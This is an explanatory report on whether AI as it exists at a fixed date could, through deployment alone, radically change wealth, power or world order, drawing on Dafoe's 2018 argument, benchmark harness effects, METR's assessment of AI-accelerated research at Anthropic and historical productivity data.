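# Whether existing AI, with no further progress, could reshape wealth, power and world order

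## The claim and where it comes from

The sufficiency hypothesis is the claim that the artificial intelligence (AI) existing at a given date could radically change wealth, power or world order through deployment alone. Algorithms and chip designs would stop improving after that date, but companies, armies and governments would keep using the existing systems in more places and on a larger scale. The literature has no settled name for the claim, so this report uses "sufficiency hypothesis" for convenience.

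The claim makes sense because of how modern AI is made. Developers usually train a neural network instead of writing rules for a program to follow. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training changes those values step by step until the network does well at a task. The final values are the model's weights. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, and anyone who holds the weights can run as many copies as their computers allow. If all research stopped tomorrow, the weights would still exist and still work.

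### Dafoe's argument

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Wiblin and Harris (2018) published the interview on 18 May. Dafoe probably recorded it some months earlier, since he refers to "2017 AI" and mentions a talk he has just given at the Effective Altruism Global conference in London, which his list of *Select Recorded Talks* dates to 2017.

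Dafoe asked listeners to suppose that the AI of the day saw no more structural improvement. Moore's law, the long trend of fitting more transistors on a chip, stops "in its tracks", and so does scientific improvement in algorithms, but people still collect more data, build more sensors and add computing capacity. Computing capacity can grow without better chips because factories can keep making existing ones. Even then, he said, one could already see "extreme systemic risks" that might emerge from AI.

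Extra computing capacity matters because it can run more copies of an AI system. Later in the interview, Dafoe estimated that training a system could take up to 100 million times the computing power of running it, so the machines that trained it might then run 10 million copies. He was talking about a future system with human-level ability, and his ratio was rough and based on the methods of the time, but the reasoning applies to any trained model.

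He meant narrow AI, systems that perform a limited range of tasks. In a talk in Boston, Dafoe (2017) had described what the best of them could do. Image classifiers had surpassed people. A DeepMind program learned Atari games from only the pixels and the score, and within about a day it played a range of them at a superhuman level. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go after playing some 10 million games against itself. None of these systems could do what the others did. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the field, Dafoe (2018) reported that AI was near or above human level at translation, face recognition and driving, but could not answer what look like simple common-sense questions.

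He saw four dangers in systems like these. One was that applying AI to industry could greatly increase unemployment and inequality.

Another was natural oligopoly. An AI service can cost almost nothing to supply to one more customer, and each customer's data improve the algorithm, which attracts more customers. A firm that is ahead therefore tends to stay ahead. Dafoe's examples were Google, Facebook and Amazon, but he was more interested in the political consequence. For decades countries had accepted that free trade made them all richer. If a few foreign firms were going to keep most of the gains from AI, governments might return to economic nationalism and build up protected national champions, as they had done with oil companies, cars and commercial aircraft. He said China had already shut out American companies and built up its own.

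Surveillance and repression were one item on Dafoe's list. Sensors and algorithms could identify people by face, gait or behaviour, follow what they say and do, pick out those who might obstruct a political aim, and target each of them with persuasion. Dafoe observed that many authoritarian governments have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on citizens. Autonomous weapons whose chain of command bypasses humans would remove that protection.

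The remaining danger was to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers deter a first strike by keeping missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, which are meant to survive an attack so that they can be used to retaliate. Dafoe thought that AI might locate most of these weapons by analysing satellite images, undersea sensor readings and even behaviour on social networks. Hypersonic missiles would also leave leaders fewer minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

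Dafoe's list varied. His slides for *International Security and the AI Revolution*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017, were titled *Governing the AI Revolution* and listed six "extreme challenges from near-term AI". The two additions to the four were military advantage and accidents in critical systems that depend on AI. The slides also included conditions that he mostly left out when speaking: mass displacement follows if AI replaces labour rather than complementing it, and oligopoly follows if AI industries are natural monopolies.

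Those conditions show how much the argument leaves open. Dafoe gave no probabilities or dates for the four dangers, and he described them with "could" and "may". He was also less strict about "AI alone" than the thought experiment suggests. The nuclear case depends on hypersonic missiles and undersea sensor networks, both of which Dafoe listed in the agenda as strategic technologies separate from AI. The surveillance case needs a government that wants such a system. When Wiblin remarked that it required only a willing major state, Dafoe agreed and added that a public with any power would also have to fail to defend itself.

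In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he addressed why anyone would make those choices. He said that technology opens a door, and military and economic competition forces people through it. Once one group gains an advantage from a new tool, its rivals must adopt the tool or lose ground. This mechanism also needs no further invention, because it works with whatever technology is available.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

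The four dangers rested on a view of AI as "the new electricity", a technology that would transform every sector of the economy. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies. Dafoe's *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, defines them as technologies that give many processes a valuable input and make important complementary inventions possible. Steam engines, printing and computers are standard examples.

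The comparison helps the sufficiency hypothesis, though less than it first appears. In the chapter, Dafoe points out that early versions of these technologies, such as a cumbersome printing press or a slow prototype railway, often looked harmless. Their effect became revolutionary after "several generations of improvement, deployment, complementary innovations, and adaptation". Without further improvement in AI, the world could still deploy it, invent things that complement it and adapt to it. But Dafoe adds that general-purpose technologies tend to be more transformative the longer they can keep improving. The strength of the analogy depends on questions such as how much of electricity's effect came from better generators and motors, and how much from factories learning to use the ones they had.

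### An answer to sceptics

Dafoe's claim about existing AI arose from a question about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at all important tasks. Wiblin had asked him what he would say to listeners who thought superintelligence was far away or harmless. Dafoe proposed setting it aside and talking about transformative AI, which he described as AI that could radically disrupt wealth, power or world order. Some people believed that this too was many decades away.

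His "easiest response" was that governments should hold a portfolio of policy investments against different risks. Anyone who cannot confidently rule out a large risk should want some research and policy effort to go towards it. He then gave the argument from existing AI as a more direct reply.

The portfolio reply starts from the premise that transformative AI may well be distant and requires only some doubt about this, so it can't persuade a listener who feels sure. The argument from existing AI can persuade that listener because it doesn't depend on any forecast about technology. But it does require evidence that present systems could throw millions out of work or make submarines detectable, which the portfolio reply doesn't need. Dafoe only sketched how each might happen.

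Dafoe then turned to the case for rapid progress. In a survey of AI researchers, the average or median estimate was about a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence within ten years and about 30% within twenty-five. Dafoe said that technology would bring "a whole other set of governance challenges". He thought progress mattered, but he also held that people who don't expect it still have reason to worry.

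### The research agenda of August 2018

Dafoe's written work from the same year is hard to square with the interview. In the agenda, dated 27 August 2018, Dafoe defines transformative AI as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power", and explains in a footnote that "advanced AI" refers loosely to systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. Under these definitions, no 2018 system can count as transformative, whatever its effects. If the argument in the interview is correct, existing AI could radically change welfare, wealth and power and still not qualify as transformative AI.

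The difference goes beyond the definition, where loose drafting might explain it, since "gestures towards" is not a strict criterion. Near the start of the agenda, Dafoe names four sources of catastrophic risk "stemming from advanced AI", including great-power nuclear war and robust totalitarianism through autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors. In the interview, he had argued that AI as it then stood could create dangers similar to both.

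Elsewhere in the agenda he comes closer to what he said in the interview. He writes that AI could be transformative through "incremental effects", such as gradual changes in the cost or performance of things it can already do, until these transform industries and world order. In a note he adds that AI with no especially novel capability might displace enough workers to cause a political and economic crisis on the scale of the Great Depression. The chapters on politics cover inequality, oligopoly, AI nationalism, surveillance and autonomous repression, much as the interview did.

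This only partly eases the tension, because the thought experiment in the interview had ruled out even incremental performance gains from better algorithms and chips. The agenda supports the weaker claim that AI could change the world without a dramatic breakthrough, whereas the sufficiency hypothesis is that it could do so without even small improvements.

The most likely explanation is that the two texts served different purposes. Dafoe says in the agenda's preface that it concentrates on extreme risks from advanced AI because it addresses scholars and funders who prioritize extreme stakes. Pointing to existing systems was a way to persuade doubters, but the field he wanted to build was mainly about later systems. In the *Handbook* chapter, he again stresses the challenges from "significantly more advanced AI technology".

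### From narrow AI to language models

The meaning of "existing AI" has since changed. A language model is a neural network that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. OpenAI released GPT-1, an early language model, around the middle of 2018, within weeks of the interview's publication. An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, and is now usually a language model combined with software that gives it tools. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, reserves the word "agent" for something close to an employee or an intern, while Willison prefers another definition.

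AI has advanced a great deal since 2018. By mid-2025, a user could give Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a vague description of an application and have a working version about ten minutes later, and models have improved considerably since. Dafoe's vocabulary changed accordingly. In 2018 he spoke of narrow AI, but in the later interview with 80,000 Hours, when he worked at Google DeepMind, he described his team's subject as large general-purpose models.

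By June 2025, others besides Dafoe were making the claim. That month Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025) that people sometimes say today's systems would be far more economically transformative than the internet even if all progress stopped. He disagreed, arguing that the models do not learn on the job as people do. One of the people he had in mind was Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who had told him that white-collar work should be automated within five years even if progress totally stalled.

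Bricken's version is narrower than Dafoe's, since it leaves out surveillance, war and trade, but unlike Dafoe's, it includes a deadline. It also relies on data about white-collar tasks being easy to collect, presumably for companies to train models on. If companies do that, AI progress has stopped only in a loose sense.

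## What "no further progress" holds fixed

AI progress can stop in some respects and continue in others, because an AI system has parts that people can change separately. Training produces the model's weights. Engineers build a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The system runs on chips and works on data from its users and sensors. If developers stopped looking for better algorithms, they could still use the current ones to train new weights. They could also improve the harness without changing the weights.

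The sufficiency hypothesis has three versions, which differ in what can change after the stop date, the date at which we imagine progress ending. In the strict version, the models stay exactly as they were on that date and only their use spreads. In the build-out version, people keep the same models but may add chips of existing design, sensors, software and new ways of organising work. In the retraining version, developers may also use existing methods to train new models, on new data or with more computing power.

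| Change after the stop date | Strict | Build-out | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| More users and uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New harnesses | No | Yes | Yes |
| More chips | No | Yes, of existing design | Yes, of existing design |
| Cheaper chips | No | Only through cheaper manufacture | Only through cheaper manufacture |
| New data | As input to the model | As input to the model | As input and for training |
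| New sensors and robots | No | Yes, if existing models can operate them | Yes, with newly trained models if needed |
| Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | No | No | Yes |
| New weights trained from scratch | No | No | Yes, by existing methods |
| New algorithms or chip designs | No | No | No |

Under the strict version, AI use could still grow, because developers could run existing models on the chips they now use for training. By Dafoe's rough ratio, those chips would run a great many copies.

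Fine-tuning is harder to place. It belongs to the retraining version because it changes the weights and produces a model that did not exist at the stop date, but companies often regard it as part of installing a product. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records, for example, would probably call this deployment.

### What Dafoe's wording allows

Dafoe's thought experiment doesn't fit neatly into any column because, in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he allowed more data and computing power without saying what they were for. A government might use them to run an existing face-recognition program on more cameras, which is build-out, or a company might use them to train a larger model, which is retraining.

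Surveillance, one of his examples, can spread with existing recognition programs. His argument about oligopoly, however, depends on the algorithm being retrained, because it assumes that customers' data improves it.

Later in the same interview, Dafoe described the books and other text on the internet as a "data overhang", material that already exists but that machines can't yet make sense of. He gave this as a reason progress might be surprisingly fast. So he seems to have counted a system that learns from the world's text as future progress, and probably did not mean to include it in what 2017 AI could do.

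His words can still be read as permitting much of what followed, though he did not say so. Google researchers published the Transformer design in 2017, and all current frontier models use it, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Under the retraining version, developers could have kept training larger Transformers on more text. Part of the progress since then came from computing power, which has grown three- to fourfold a year at frontier companies, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by 80,000 Hours. A 2018 stop would have ruled out the better chips behind some of that growth. It would also have ruled out better algorithms, which the same article estimates have each year more than tripled the number of models that a given set of chips could run.

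### The same model with a better harness

In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out. ARC Prize's write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the model two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference in scores came from the harness. On the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that earlier work stayed available. The higher score also cost less, about $18,800 compared with $26,100. TNW points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter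 with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, so the new model accounts for the first 55 points of improvement and the adapter for the next 37. The widely quoted comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% combines both effects. Under the build-out version, engineers could have changed only the harness, not the weights.

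*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect that OpenAI had found in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra support the same conclusion.

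Whether this counts as progress depends on when the harness appeared. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, so even the strict version with a September 2026 stop date covers the 99.9% result. A harness that engineers invented after that date would belong to the build-out version, though Dafoe's ban on "structural improvements in AI performance" might exclude it altogether.

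A frozen model can also write part of its own harness. When ARC Prize tested Astra in a setting where it could run code, Astra built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs to handle navigation, handle combat and model the patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened. Forbidding this under the strict version would rule out ordinary use of a programming agent. But if users save such programs and give them to the next copy of the model, the harness improves while the weights stay the same, and the strict version gradually becomes the build-out version.

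The gain may be this large only on this benchmark. ARC Prize cautions that its games, unlike most of the world, have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals.

### Enough data to automate office work

Bricken made his claim about white-collar work in May 2025, in a conversation with Patel and Sholto Douglas, a colleague at Anthropic. He expected it to hold "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed that the existing algorithms would suffice, "provided you have enough of the right kinds of data", and he thought the cost trivial next to the salaries at stake.

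When Patel asked what developers would do with the data, Douglas said they would first train a model on records of people at work, and he imagined having "every screen in America" to learn from. They would then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A model that can already complete most of a long task can learn from an outcome that is easy to judge, such as whether a website works and whether people like it. A weaker model needs a reward every few words, which makes training far slower.

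This version of "no further progress" holds algorithms fixed but allows retraining. Each round of training produces new weights, so anyone who saw only the resulting products would say that AI was advancing quickly. If Bricken and Douglas are right, existing methods are enough to automate office work. That does not mean existing models are enough, and their insistence on so much new training suggests that they did not think existing models were.

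Even with existing methods, what AI can do depends heavily on how much data and computing power training requires. Patel asked whether long tasks would slow progress, since a model uses more computing power before it gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. Bricken replied that people practise the hard parts of a task separately and that models could do the same. Douglas conceded that improvement in biology would have to wait for cells to grow, but expected developers to run many other tasks in parallel. Their answers give reasons for optimism but no estimate of how much data or computing power a given job would need.

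Douglas also applied the argument to robots. He thought they lag behind programming agents mainly because the internet has a vast amount of code but no comparable record of human movement. He expected robotics to advance about as fast as software engineering, given movement recordings from a reasonable fraction of the population. The retraining version could then extend to much manual work, while the build-out version is limited to what existing models can make a robot do.

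### Whether a 2026 agent is narrow

Dafoe made his argument about narrow AI. That term suited a program that only played Go, but it describes Astra poorly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims leading results in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, as well as 98% on the hardest tier of a research-mathematics benchmark. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but even a much weaker system with that range would not be narrow in the 2018 sense.

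This doesn't show that Astra matches people at everything. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it declined to say that Astra qualifies. Anthropic reports that its own models can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but still fall well short in choosing which goals to pursue. Bricken called models with such uneven abilities "spiky".

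Agents of this kind are therefore neither narrow nor fully general, so a stop date describes the available AI better than either word. Dafoe could tell sceptics that the dangers he described required only specialised programs. Making the claim about the AI available in late 2026 requires sceptics to accept much more about what AI can do, although they can now test those abilities themselves.

### Stopping in 2018, 2022 or late 2026

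If AI progress had stopped in 2018, governments and companies could still have deployed face recognition, machine translation and programs that each excelled at one kind of task. Of Dafoe's four dangers, surveillance would be the easiest to bring about with these systems. Mass unemployment would be harder, because none of them could follow written instructions for an ordinary office job.

A stop at the end of 2022 adds the chatbot, since OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Offices could use it to draft text, answer questions and write short pieces of code, but someone would have to check the output and copy it to where it was needed. Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that even a year later, Anthropic's chatbot Claude couldn't view a photo or look anything up. Anthropic says that in March 2024 its best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four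 minutes. The strict version for 2022 would have to rely on a weaker model.

If AI progress stopped in late 2026, companies could hand whole pieces of work to agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person twelve hours. In its first weeks of use, the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software.

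The late-2026 date also leaves open whether "existing AI" includes models that haven't been released. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic had three internal models that autumn that were better than any the public had seen. A ban on new training would still let Anthropic sell them, while a ban on new releases would leave everyone else with older models.

The available systems differ so much between dates that evidence about one date's systems is hard to apply to claims about another's. The abilities of 2026 agents do not support the strict 2018 claim, and disappointment with the chatbots of 2022 does not refute a claim about agents. The retraining version makes these distinctions less sharp, because developers who stopped inventing new methods in 2018 could still have trained larger language models with the methods they had.

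### When existing AI does AI research

Wide deployment means using AI wherever it is useful, including in AI research. This hardly mattered with a 2018 stop date, because AlphaGo could not design a better version of itself. By May 2026, though, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems. If people deploy such agents everywhere, it is hard to see why progress would stop.

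Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that these figures don't represent speed-ups of real training runs.

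In another experiment, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

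In November, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and staff. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

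Outsiders can't verify much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details might show others how to go faster, and added that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research. METR thought the true acceleration might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The blogger Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that the underlying rate has not changed.

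Reports by staff are weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave those answers very little weight, and the trials that METR (2026) described in February support that judgment. Experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. Those who returned for a later trial were an estimated 18% faster, but the uncertainty interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower, and METR suspected that the trial had lost the programmers and tasks with most to gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the growth in Anthropic's code to argue that coding agents had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

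For the sufficiency hypothesis, however, the speed-up matters less than what AI could achieve if human researchers stopped work. METR's findings make the assumption of no further progress more plausible. Anthropic's staff mostly used the models as assistants, and METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. If the researchers all stopped work in late 2026, progress would probably slow sharply even with every existing agent still running. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part, so the assumption may be much less plausible with a stop date of 2027 or 2028.

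Adding chips causes a related difficulty. 80,000 Hours points out that each doubling of computing power gives companies twice as much for running models and twice as much for training them. Revenue from wider use then pays for still more chips. The build-out version therefore has to assume that something stops companies from training a better model, even though they have the money and a growing number of machines that could do it.

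Progress could stop for technical reasons. Anthropic describes a future in which larger training runs stop helping and only a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, would restart progress. The build-out version fits this future well, because extra chips would have little use except running existing models. The retraining version fits less well, because it needs new training to keep improving models, at least for particular jobs.

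Anthropic also mentions shortages of energy or computing power. These would slow deployment as well as research, so they fit the strict version better than the build-out version.

The remaining possibility is a rule or an agreement, such as a stricter form of the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive called for in September 2026. Its terms would determine which version of "no further progress" applied. A ban on large training runs, for instance, might still allow fine-tuning and new harnesses.

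### Planning device and forecast

Developers who discuss a freeze mostly don't expect one. Anthropic says it would expect major changes in the world "even if model capabilities were frozen at today's level", but it considers a freeze unlikely and includes the case for completeness. Douglas assumed a stall in algorithmic progress for the sake of argument, but said he did not believe one was happening. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. It was not confident in that conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

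Assuming a freeze in AI progress is still useful for planning, however likely a real freeze is. Dafoe used the assumption to separate dangers that depend on future inventions from dangers that do not. A government can also use it to estimate how much disruption to prepare for from systems already on sale, even if it expects better ones next year.

However, the effect of existing AI is not necessarily a minimum, because further progress could also reduce some risks. Anthropic says that since Mythos Preview the bottleneck in cyber defence has moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. A later model that repaired software as quickly as existing ones find its flaws would make the world safer than it would be with existing models alone.

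## What would count as radical change

People who agree on a stop date and on what "no further progress" means can still disagree about the sufficiency hypothesis, because they have changes of very different sizes in mind. Consultants have written that AI is "transforming" finance, while other writers reserve the word for changes as large as the invention of farming.

### Definitions of transformative AI

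In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in several ways. It might do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It might be able to perform, unaided and at a similar cost to human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016. It might also drive the transition directly through surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other use.

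The condition about jobs and wages is a poor test of a hypothesis about deployment because it measures what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A system could meet it on the day its developer finished training, before anyone had lost a job.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser writes that most readers underestimated how large a change Open Philanthropy meant. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change following the first industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the world wars or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. The IMF (2025) suggests that we may be living through a fourth industrial revolution as groundbreaking as the earlier ones. Even if that is correct, the change might be too small to meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative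 AI.

In his research agenda, Dafoe placed "radical changes" between the mundane reorganisation of industries and changes on Karnofsky's scale, which he called "revolutionary impacts". He argued that this broader concept lets researchers contribute to the wider conversation about AI and learn from it, though it may distract them from the most important effects. He also wanted researchers to notice small achievements that might have massive consequences. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* compares several definitions and adopts his.

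Dafoe's definition includes no measure, but elsewhere in the agenda he mentions changes comparable to "the nuclear revolution or even the industrial revolution". The nuclear comparison suggests that radical change need not be economic, since nuclear weapons transformed relations between great powers without changing how most people earned a living.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to make such comparisons more exact. They count a change as transformative only if it is "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. That can't be enough by itself, since the QWERTY keyboard has also proved very hard to replace. They therefore also consider how many parts of life a change affects and how large it is, which gives them three levels:

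| Level | What changes | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, usually with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The measures of human progress themselves, or trends that had seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

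Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of the AI of their day, for example in surveillance and swarms of armed drones, could plausibly be narrowly transformative without any technical advance. This is the sufficiency hypothesis applied to power and war. For the middle level, they pointed to further progress, including larger language models. Developers have since built those models, so they can count as existing AI if the stop date is late 2026.

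Some definitions exclude existing AI whatever its effects on jobs or governments. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, defines transformative AI as AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people do, and no existing system comes close. A fair test has to be based on outcomes. Wealth, power within states and world order each need a separate test.

### Wealth

The industrial revolution is an awkward measure of radical change in wealth because it was so slow. British output per worker rose by only about 16% between 1770 and 1820, according to *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020). At its 1990–2003 growth rate, the United States took about eight years to achieve the same increase. The growth rates below come from *The Contribution of New Technology to Economic Growth* (Crafts, 2010).

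| Country and period | Growth in labour productivity, % a year |
|---|---|
| Great Britain, 1760–1801 | 0.2 |
| Great Britain, 1801–1831 | 0.5 |
| Great Britain, 1831–1873 | 1.25 |
| United States, 1855–1890 | 1.1 |
| United States, 1905–1927 | 2.0 |
| United States, 1966–1989 | 1.2 |
| United States, 1990–2003 | 1.8 |

Many things besides new machines affect these rates. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) estimates how much individual technologies contributed. Computing and communications added about 0.7 percentage points a year to American growth from 1974 to the mid-1990s, and more than twice that in the late 1990s. Electricity added roughly one point a year in the 1920s. About 0.3 of that came from electrical equipment, and most of the rest from factories redesigned around electric motors. Steam added less per year than either. By 2006, computing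 had raised labour productivity about as much as steam did between 1760 and 1910.

Computing's annual contribution was therefore larger than the steam engine's. The industrial revolution was exceptional because growth continued and sped up. Crafts (2021) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that its essence was "the invention of a new method of invention", which raised technological progress in the long run. This is compatible with the sufficiency hypothesis, because AI that had stopped improving could still help people invent drugs, materials or machines.

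A reasonable lower bar for radical change is one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year, for twenty years, across a large economy. That would match electricity's contribution in the 1920s but last twice as long, and it would leave output per worker about 22% higher than otherwise. This bar roughly matches Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level.

Karnofsky's bar is far higher. British productivity growth rose about sixfold between the late eighteenth century and the mid-nineteenth. A sixfold rise from the American rate of 1990–2003 would bring productivity growth to about 11% a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) adds to Karnofsky's definition the requirement that the transition take much less time than the earlier revolutions did.

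Wealth can also change hands without growing much. Economists usually measure this by the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and land. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that Britain's labour share fell from about 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, and some economists cite this as a warning about AI. Crafts disputes the estimate because Allen adjusted wages for the cost of living, when income shares should be calculated using the prices of everything the economy produces. With that correction and newer data, Crafts finds that the labour share rose slightly, to about 60%. Profits also rose, from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, mainly at the expense of landowners.

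A fall of ten percentage points in the labour share within twenty years would be more than twice as fast as the decline Allen found, and would count as radical on either historian's figures. Lasting unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression would also count as radical. Either could happen while total output grew at an ordinary rate. But the labour share is an incomplete measure, because it doesn't show whether a few owners receive most of the profits or a few employees receive most of the pay.

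### Power within states

All rulers depend on citizens to produce goods and pay taxes, on soldiers and police to enforce orders, and on officials to run the administration. If enough of these people refuse, the ruler has to give way or lose office. AI would count as causing radical change if it let rulers keep power permanently after losing the cooperation of a group they used to need.

A government might read every message its citizens send and still rely on thousands of police officers being willing to make arrests, so more surveillance alone doesn't meet this test. The change becomes radical if surveillance stops opponents from organising at all, if autonomous weapons can replace soldiers who won't fire, or if AI agents can do the work of officials who have resigned. Even then, rulers would need taxpayers unless AI also produced most of the wealth.

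Dafoe feared that control could shift from the public to elites, especially leaders, which would leave democracies vulnerable to totalitarianism. He also thought AI might make governments more accountable. A lasting increase in accountability would also count as radical change, because it would make rulers more dependent on their citizens.

Irreversibility is the hardest part to establish. However harsh a regime is, it still depends on others if voters, a general strike or a coup can remove it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wrote that a government with enough money could already carry out widespread surveillance, and that this might permanently change how well authoritarian states can suppress dissent. They added that whether this happens depends more on politics than on technology.

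### World order

World order would change radically if AI altered the ranking of states, nuclear deterrence or the trading system.

The ranking of states changes radically if a state enters or leaves the small group of great powers, or if the strongest gains a lead that the others can't offset even by acting together. Deterrence changes radically if a nuclear power can no longer count on retaliating after a first strike. Even serious doubt might be enough, since a government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to use them early. The trading system changes radically if the large economies give up relatively open trade and each builds its own protected AI industry; a new tariff or export ban would not be enough.

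All of these can also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so the test must also consider the cause. Karnofsky requires AI to be "the most significant driver" of the transition, and the same standard works here. If two countries were already closing their markets to each other and AI gave them one more reason, the change would not count.

Dafoe argues that the world order might break down if governments and the public merely perceived a great military or economic potential in AI, because states would then take control of AI companies and begin a costly race. This could happen even if the potential turned out to be imaginary. It would be a radical change, but one caused by beliefs about AI, whereas the sufficiency hypothesis is about change caused by deploying it.

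### Could, probably would, and would within twenty years

A claim that existing AI *could* radically change the world requires a believable mechanism and a probability too large to ignore. Karnofsky stated such a probability carefully in 2016. He estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, a view he called moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. Someone who thought transformative AI unlikely by 2036 could accept both figures.

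The claim that existing AI *probably would* do this means that the outcome is more likely than not. Supporting it requires evidence about what companies, governments and their opponents would do, as well as a mechanism. *Would within twenty years* adds a deadline, so the speed of adoption matters too. It can be unclear what must happen by the deadline. Muehlhauser explains that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the effects of AI to arrive within its twenty-year period, only that they might be more or less "locked in" by then.

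Economists' estimates of AI's effect on productivity can seem to conflict when people mix these claims up. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested generative AI, which produces text and images, could double American productivity growth over twenty years. Daron Acemoglu's estimates are more modest, but *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that he deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead. Both could be right, because Acemoglu was estimating what to expect in the near term, while Brynjolfsson's group was describing what might happen over a period twice as long.

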